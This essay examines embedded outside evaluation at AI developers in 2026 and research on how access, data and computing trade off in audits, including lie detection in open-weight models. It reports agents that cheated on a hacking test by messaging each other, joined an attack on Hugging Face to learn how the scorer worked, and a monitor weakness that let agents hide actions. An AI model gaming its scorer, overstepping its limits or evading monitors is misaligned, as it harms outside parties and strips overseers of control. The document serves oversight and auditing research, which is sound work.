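In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No regulator was ready to investigate. CAISI could examine OpenAI's models only by agreement, and the European AI Office would not gain the power to fine developers for another three weeks. OpenAI invited in three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. By November, six METR staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations.

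These arrangements are called embedded evaluation. An outside evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Private groups were the obvious candidates because they had already done similar work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

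Governments had also focused on testing models shortly before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training, which is hard to do without working at the company.

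### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got one often looked for a way to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on a server they used to install software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

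At the end of July, OpenAI gave Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood two days at its offices. It invited them back for two days in early August, after they asked how it had compiled its records, and for two more in mid-August, after they noted that the records were incomplete. OpenAI was not obliged to fill those gaps, so it deserves credit for the return visits.

The investigators worked mostly from records: more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. To read every transcript in their six days on site, the three investigators would have had to split them up and read about 72 each per day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later wrote that these AI agents' analyses were often wrong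 or overconfident.

The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, such as how they worked together and why they joined the attack. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The day before the first visit, METR had published a longer list of questions, including whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months. In six days, the evaluators produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour but could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed its cause.

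OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

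METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators also disclosed in a footnote that they had worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the worry. But in the game-theory models, the same worry leads an examiner to keep quiet.

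METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer. Each sent one researcher, who worked on site from 21 July to 11 August with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not checked the fixes.

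This is good evidence that evaluators with inside access can find faults that a test of the finished product would miss, since customers have no access to the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face inquiry, because a detailed report could teach someone how to evade the monitor. That risk is a reason to hide the details of a weakness, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say that something had been left out.

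Even these terms gave evaluators more freedom than some earlier agreements. METR (2025) reviewed safety experiments that OpenAI had run before releasing a model's weights, but a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing a summary of the review.

### Two promises and an accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

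The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The one-page, voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but leaves open who should pay the evaluators, what they should see and whom they should report to. A company could probably comply by hiring one auditor to answer one narrow question, which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

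In private, their companies were asking for more control than the public promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

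The fear is reasonable, because METR works with several competing developers. Using a separate team for each company would address much of it. Having company observers in interviews would do more damage to the evaluation, because few engineers will criticise their employer in front of a colleague. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its talks. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

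### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

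Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Evaluators who can talk to employees may learn of problems that nobody would have thought to ask about in a document request.

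Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in defined categories. METR, which has read the redacted text, can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain restricted, but it is unclear whether METR is barred from seeing them or only from publishing them. Reuters called them off limits. An earlier version of its report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described them as subjects for redaction and included only "certain" details of the architecture. The difference could affect METR's conclusions. For example, a design change might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and METR would want to know that before relying on the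 written reasoning.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced that partnership in September, it described embedded access as "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

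On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two parts of the August risk report. It had published a similar review of the February report in May, months before Anthropic announced the tiers, so the new reviews are weak evidence of what the closer access adds.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and all three had been closely involved with METR's report on it, according to the newsletter thezvi.

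Both accounts could be true. An employee who gives evaluators a document the company had not approved for them may be both helping the evaluation and breaking company policy. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

Whatever the cause, the dismissals make an evaluator's job harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but at least some people at OpenAI have very likely become more careful. An evaluator with permission to interview engineers may still learn little if the engineers think they could be fired for an honest answer. A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows it, would help both sides.

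### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce tests the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each evaluator's access depends on its task.

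Apollo has six people there for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader task, a survey of ways OpenAI's models might be misaligned. The two have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.

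Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and what they leave out. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and also learn how the results affect decisions to release a model. The second visit could be more useful, because a good test achieves little if the company releases the model whatever the result.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. The comparison is fair, because an evaluator that reports mainly to the company it examines is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

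| Arrangement | People and task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face inquiry | Three people, six days, seven questions | Transcripts and messages, with help from staff | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general terms |
| Anthropic: METR | Six people; risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams; employees encouraged to talk | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
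| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | The narrowest of the three tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people, four months, four claims about subversion | Selected models, data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; redactions for confidentiality; staff remarks need confirmation |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, records of the run and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
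| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks; quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; approved staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internals | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo announced the most detailed publication rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

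Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two days. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors. It also lets the company decide whether the public hears about a failure that left no written record, though a refusal would make readers suspicious.

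### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Apollo's team can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

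Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover a great deal, because details of how a model was trained are valuable to a rival and useful for judging the model's risks.

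OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. But by the end of November it had not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like" access, which most people would not take to mean access through a list of approved colleagues. Nor did Altman promise a trial, though it may be sensible for a company to start with short ones before giving outsiders unrestricted access to its systems. OpenAI came closer to keeping his promise on editorial independence, since Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding and explain how redactions weaken it.

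As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements probably satisfy the accord. The newsletter also noted that none of the four studies covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. Illinois will require an auditor to check this from 2028. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices.

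### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The British AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and the European AI Office pays it a small part of its income for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The $71 million is about seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, although the donors may spread it over several years. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

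METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It used $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face inquiry, less than 1 per cent of the new commitments, so it could have paid. Paying would have made METR look more independent, but it would still have relied on OpenAI, which also gave the investigators unusually high limits on how fast they could use its models. An evaluator can get such limits, or access to an unreleased model, only from the company that develops the model.

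Some tests are expensive even when access to the model is free. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. The Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same information. A government tester might get it from its own security agencies.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's appropriation. Anthropic said it is paying its own evaluator because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". A central pool worked well in Gujarat, and AI companies could set one up without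 waiting for a law. So far they have chosen their own examiners and either paid or hosted them.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward that depends on what they find.

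METR appears to meet all three conditions. Accenture is harder to judge. The letter does not forbid a flat fee, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. Goodfire has a different kind of tie. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator has something to lose by embarrassing a possible buyer, even if neither company mentions this.

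David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing their money does not remove friendships or shared opinions. The field is so small that almost any qualified evaluator will have such ties, which is a good reason to have more than one evaluator at each company.

### Can six people examine a frontier developer?

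"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and pointed out that the large banks Anthropic compares itself to have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

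If each of the six works 220 days a year, METR has 1,320 staff-days a year at Anthropic. The test of OpenAI's monitoring system took two researchers about 16 working days each, or 32 staff-days. At that rate, if the team spent no time on preparation, meetings or negotiating redactions, it could study about 40 systems a year, which is enough to find serious faults in the systems it chooses to study.

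That is far too few to investigate every incident. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If each took the 18 staff-days that the three investigators spent on site for the Hugging Face inquiry in the summer, all 80 would take 1,440 staff-days, more than six people work in a year. Most of the incidents were presumably simpler, but the Hugging Face inquiry left out the causes.

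Krell is right if an audit means checking the whole company, but a team of six can still check particular claims. Near-employee access makes these spot checks more useful because Anthropic does not know in advance which claim the team will pursue. METR should say in each report what it did not examine, so that nobody mistakes spot checks for approval of the whole company.

Extending the arrangement to other companies will be difficult. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it put six people in each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, it would need 30, and a rule against working at two developers at once would keep it from managing with fewer.

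### If a company ends the arrangement

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators. Even if an evaluator had a contract to enforce, it would gain little from suing, because it needs the company's cooperation as well as access to its systems. METR's staff at Anthropic also use the company's hardware, so if Anthropic removed them, they would probably lose both their notes and their access.

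In the illustration of an examiner's incentives, an examiner with better access had more to lose by speaking out. METR now has more to lose at Anthropic than an evaluator with an ordinary account. But its income does not come from Anthropic, and it works with several developers, so losing one would not ruin it. A firm that depended on one developer's fees would be in a much weaker position. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned in CNBC that evaluators who rely on the companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

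An open break would also hurt the developer. Amodei and Altman made their promises in public, and former employees and journalists pointed out where OpenAI's agreements fell short in less than two days. If a company expelled an evaluator after a critical report, people would be more likely to believe the report.

But OpenAI could end the evaluators' access without expelling them, by letting their agreements run out. If the work began when the parties signed, Transluce's six weeks end in late December and Apollo's four months in March 2027. OpenAI could then call the trial a success and not invite them back, or invite them back for a narrower task, and few people would notice. Longer agreements would make a departure more noticeable, as would a promise to publish the reason for it.

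### What regulators receive

There is no sign that regulators receive the embedded evaluators' unpublished findings. Officials learn from the public reports and sometimes from testimony. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written evidence on the Hugging Face attack. METR also advises the European AI Office, but its confidentiality agreements presumably prevent it from passing on what it sees inside a company.

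Regulators could still ask the developers for unpublished findings. OpenAI has the full 61-page report on the weaknesses in its monitoring, and Anthropic has whatever it removes from METR's publications. The AI Office has already asked developers what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations. It could also ask for the reports, which would take its 36 officials far less work than repeating the tests.

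If it did so regularly, developers might ask evaluators to put less in writing, or give them less to find. California's lawsuit could have the same effect, since a court may order OpenAI to produce internal documents. A narrower rule would do less harm. It could require developers to tell the regulator only about serious dangers that an evaluator has found and the developer has not fixed within, say, 30 days. Most of the evaluators' work would then stay confidential, and a developer could keep a finding from the regulator by fixing the problem in time.

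California has begun to give evaluators some official standing. In September its governor signed two bills, CNBC reported, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both, though OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

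## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

METR's staff can use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do, but most auditors will have less access. An auditor who cannot see inside a model might ask for more test queries or more computing power instead. To judge whether that is enough, the auditor needs to know how well one resource makes up for another. Until November 2026, researchers had mostly debated access by itself. That month, Goyal and colleagues published measurements of how access, data and computing power trade off in three simple audits.

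### The argument over black-box access

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked at the kinds of access that earlier studies had used most and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access outside researchers needed. They found that lack of access often limited research, but that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They made recommendations for a "research API" that would give outsiders only the access their work requires. Interviews are a good way to learn which functions a developer should build first, but they can't show how much worse an audit becomes without those functions. Also, most researchers will ask for all the access they could use.

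In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs. Hurel and colleagues summarise several of their objections. Auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions affect which ones they try. They may also misunderstand why an input led to an output, because they don't know how the developer designed the model. For example, an auditor might find that a chatbot refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in French, and blame the model's training when the real cause is a separate filter that reads only English. More queries would let the auditor test more inputs, but even thousands more might not reveal the filter.

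In the hidden-objective exercise mentioned earlier, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, the team with only an API failed, which seemed to support Casper's side. But the successful team had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result doesn't show whether it needed both or only one of them. It also doesn't show whether the API team would have succeeded with many more queries. In a different test, which Goyal and colleagues also cite, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found that deception detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than black-box ones.

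### What a developer risks at each level

Hurel and colleagues approached the question from the developer's side. After three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, they drew up a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker in a meaningful way, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

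| Access | Stealing the model | Tampering with it | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, including word probabilities and reasoning | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
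| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects later users. Prompting and test results carry the least. Prompting still rates "high" for getting around safeguards, since most jailbreaks work that way, and "medium" for theft because of distillation. A developer that offers more queries in place of deeper access therefore lowers one risk but raises another.

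The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The larger problem for an auditor negotiating access is that the matrix puts activations and weights in the same row. A thief could run the model with stolen weights, but not with the activations from 100 replies. The "high" rating for theft comes mainly from the weights, so a developer shouldn't use it to refuse a request for a few activations.

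### Seven steps to an exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues started with full access to the models they audited, and then took resources away to see how much worse the audit became. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe, here a small neural network that does the auditor's job. It takes whatever information the auditor has and returns a verdict or an estimate.
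4. List the resources, and choose several amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a clumsy design doesn't make a resource look useless.
7. Draw curves that join the combinations with equal scores.

Each curve joins combinations of resources that give an audit the same average error, much as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. Suppose an auditor makes the same average error with 1,000 yes-or-no answers as with 200 answers that also show the model's raw scores. Both combinations lie on the same curve, and at that point the raw scores replace 800 queries, though the rate may differ elsewhere on the curve. If a curve runs parallel to the axis for one resource, adding more of that resource does not reduce the error.

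Working out the curves requires knowing the right answers in advance, so a regulator could not do it during a real audit. The curves also show only what the researchers' probes could do, and a better method might get more out of the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks, using the same three resources in each: access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the model's final output back through its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts. Computing power meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, not money or the chips an auditor needs to run the model being tested. They used this measure because a larger probe can learn more complicated patterns.

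They scored the first task by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If the true gaps for three models are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the auditor estimates 0.12, 0.17 and 0.31, the errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, which average 0.02. They scored the other two tasks by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

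### Measuring a fairness gap

The first audit estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of "yes" outputs. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which takes five numbers, including one that identifies the group, and outputs yes or no. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

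For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, with the classifier's responses. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A large probe with 100 queries was quite accurate even when it had only the yes-or-no answers.

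Looking inside the model adds little because the gap between groups is defined by the model's answers. An auditor with plenty of queries wouldn't need a probe and could just subtract one group's rate of "yes" answers from the other's. If each group gets a "yes" about half the time, the typical error is about 0.08 with 50 queries per group and about 0.008 with 5,000.

A regulator checking a lending model for discrimination could therefore give up access to the model's internals and lose very little. It should insist on enough queries and on choosing the test cases itself, because the developer could pick cases that its model handles evenly. The regulator would also need realistic applicant profiles with known demographic groups, which may be harder to get than the queries.

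### Catching a developer that swaps answers

An auditor who relies on a developer to report the model's answers has to trust that they are genuine. In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's response to another. For example, if the model would refuse a loan to the applicant the auditor asks about, the developer could query it about a similar applicant whom it accepts and send back that answer.

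Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers of the same shape for this task. For each query, they substituted the most similar case that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They matched the confidence because a simpler version of the cheat, which used the nearest case with the opposite answer, had been too easy to catch. The model was usually unsure about that case, so the raw score revealed the swap almost every time. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the cheat is designed.

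With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or how much data it had. On average across probe sizes and amounts of data, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the query the developer had actually run. Together these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

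More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, but made little difference after that. A probe trained on a single query per classifier performed barely better than chance at any level of access. A larger probe rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

If the developer showed only final answers here, no number of queries would make up for it. The regulator could accept a limit of 100 queries per model, and perhaps do without the middle layer, but it would need the raw scores and the layers at both ends. It could also make the swap harder by having examiners send their queries straight to the model on a server they can inspect, which gives the developer fewer chances to substitute an answer. Once a model is on sale, examiners can repeat some queries from an ordinary customer's account, which the developer would not know to treat differently.

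The developer in this experiment reported real hidden layers from the wrong query. A more dishonest developer could invent hidden layers to fit the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently would be hard, and that detecting the fakes would take a sophisticated probe and many samples, but they did not test this.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task is closer to the audits that governments want. Goyal and colleagues used four language models whose weights anyone can download (Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5), with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of replies labelled as honest or lies.

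A user asks the model whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city. A separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional dish. To separate lies from mistakes, a false reply counts as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right when it isn't told to deceive.

The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Further levels of access added a summary of the word probabilities and then hidden layers from six depths, starting near the output. These are the average scores across the four models, for the largest probe:

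| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The hidden layer nearest the output added about 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method much simpler than a neural network, did about as well as the best probes.

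### Thirty times the data or one hidden layer

The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. So on average, having one hidden layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as much data. Given 100 random pairs of a lie and an honest reply, the three probes would put about 10, 8 and 2 pairs in the wrong order, respectively.

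The average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Mistral the extra data helped more than the layer, and on Gemma they helped about equally. Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.910 for the extra data and 0.905 for the layer, so the claim that data cannot replace access in this task depends heavily on Qwen.

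Access to one hidden layer still helped a lot on all four models. On Mistral, where it helped least in this comparison, 180 transcripts with the layer worked as well as 3,000 without it. An auditor who can get only a few transcripts should therefore push hard for one layer. An auditor who already has 3,000 should push for it too, because no model averaged above 0.94 without hidden layers, and all four scored above 0.96 with one.

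The probe might have done better with more varied data, such as 3,000 different statements, but the experiment cannot show how much better. Each model had fewer than 470 different statements, and by 3,000 transcripts the probe had been trained on every statement set aside for training. The later transcripts mostly repeated the same statements in other conversations.

A regulator looking for lies of this kind could do without the deeper layers and avoid paying for larger probes, and it might even accept a compressed version of the one layer it needs. The full activations come to between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers for every token of a reply. Goyal and colleagues averaged these over the whole reply, then combined the averages at random into 256 numbers for their probe. A developer could do the same on its own machines and hand over only the 256 numbers, which should reveal much less about its design.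 Compression lowers accuracy somewhat. With 3,000 transcripts, logistic regression scored between 0.971 and 0.997 on the compressed layer, depending on the model, and between 0.994 and 1.000 on the full one.

The auditor would have to watch the compression or run the code for it, because otherwise the developer could send numbers from a different reply, as in the second task. The regulator should not agree in advance to work from text alone. With 3,000 transcripts, text alone scored 0.93 on Gemma but only 0.80 on Mistral, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model cannot tell which of the two it resembles.

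### When the lies are of a new kind

All of these scores are for lies that somebody instructed a model to tell. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model denies knowing it. In the second, the model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives. In the third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

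With all the data and every layer, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on the wrong-answer lies, no better than guessing and slightly worse than the 0.57 and 0.56 they scored without any hidden layers. More transcripts of the old kind of lie did not help either. With every layer available, the average on new lies was 0.70 after 100 transcripts and 0.67 after 3,000.

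The probe was probably fitted too closely to one kind of lie. It never received the instruction to deceive, but the model did, and the model's hidden layers may have carried traces of it. If so, the probe was partly detecting the instruction rather than the lie. The results on new lies fit this explanation fairly well. Llama's best score on them, 0.81, was for lies about its character, some of which also followed an instruction to lie. If a model deceived its developer for its own reasons, there would be no such instruction for the probe to detect.

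Qwen is an apparent exception, because its probe scored 0.87 when the model denied dangerous knowledge without being told to lie. Most of Qwen's honest replies in that test said it did know the answer, so a probe could do well by telling a yes from a no. On the denials alone, the score fell to 0.62.

An auditor should therefore ask for examples of a variety of lies. A few hundred lies of several other kinds would be more useful than an extra 2,000 instructed lies, and access to hidden layers does not make up for a lack of variety. These examples are hard to obtain because someone has to establish what the model "believes" before anyone can label a reply as a lie.

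### Using the rates on a frontier model

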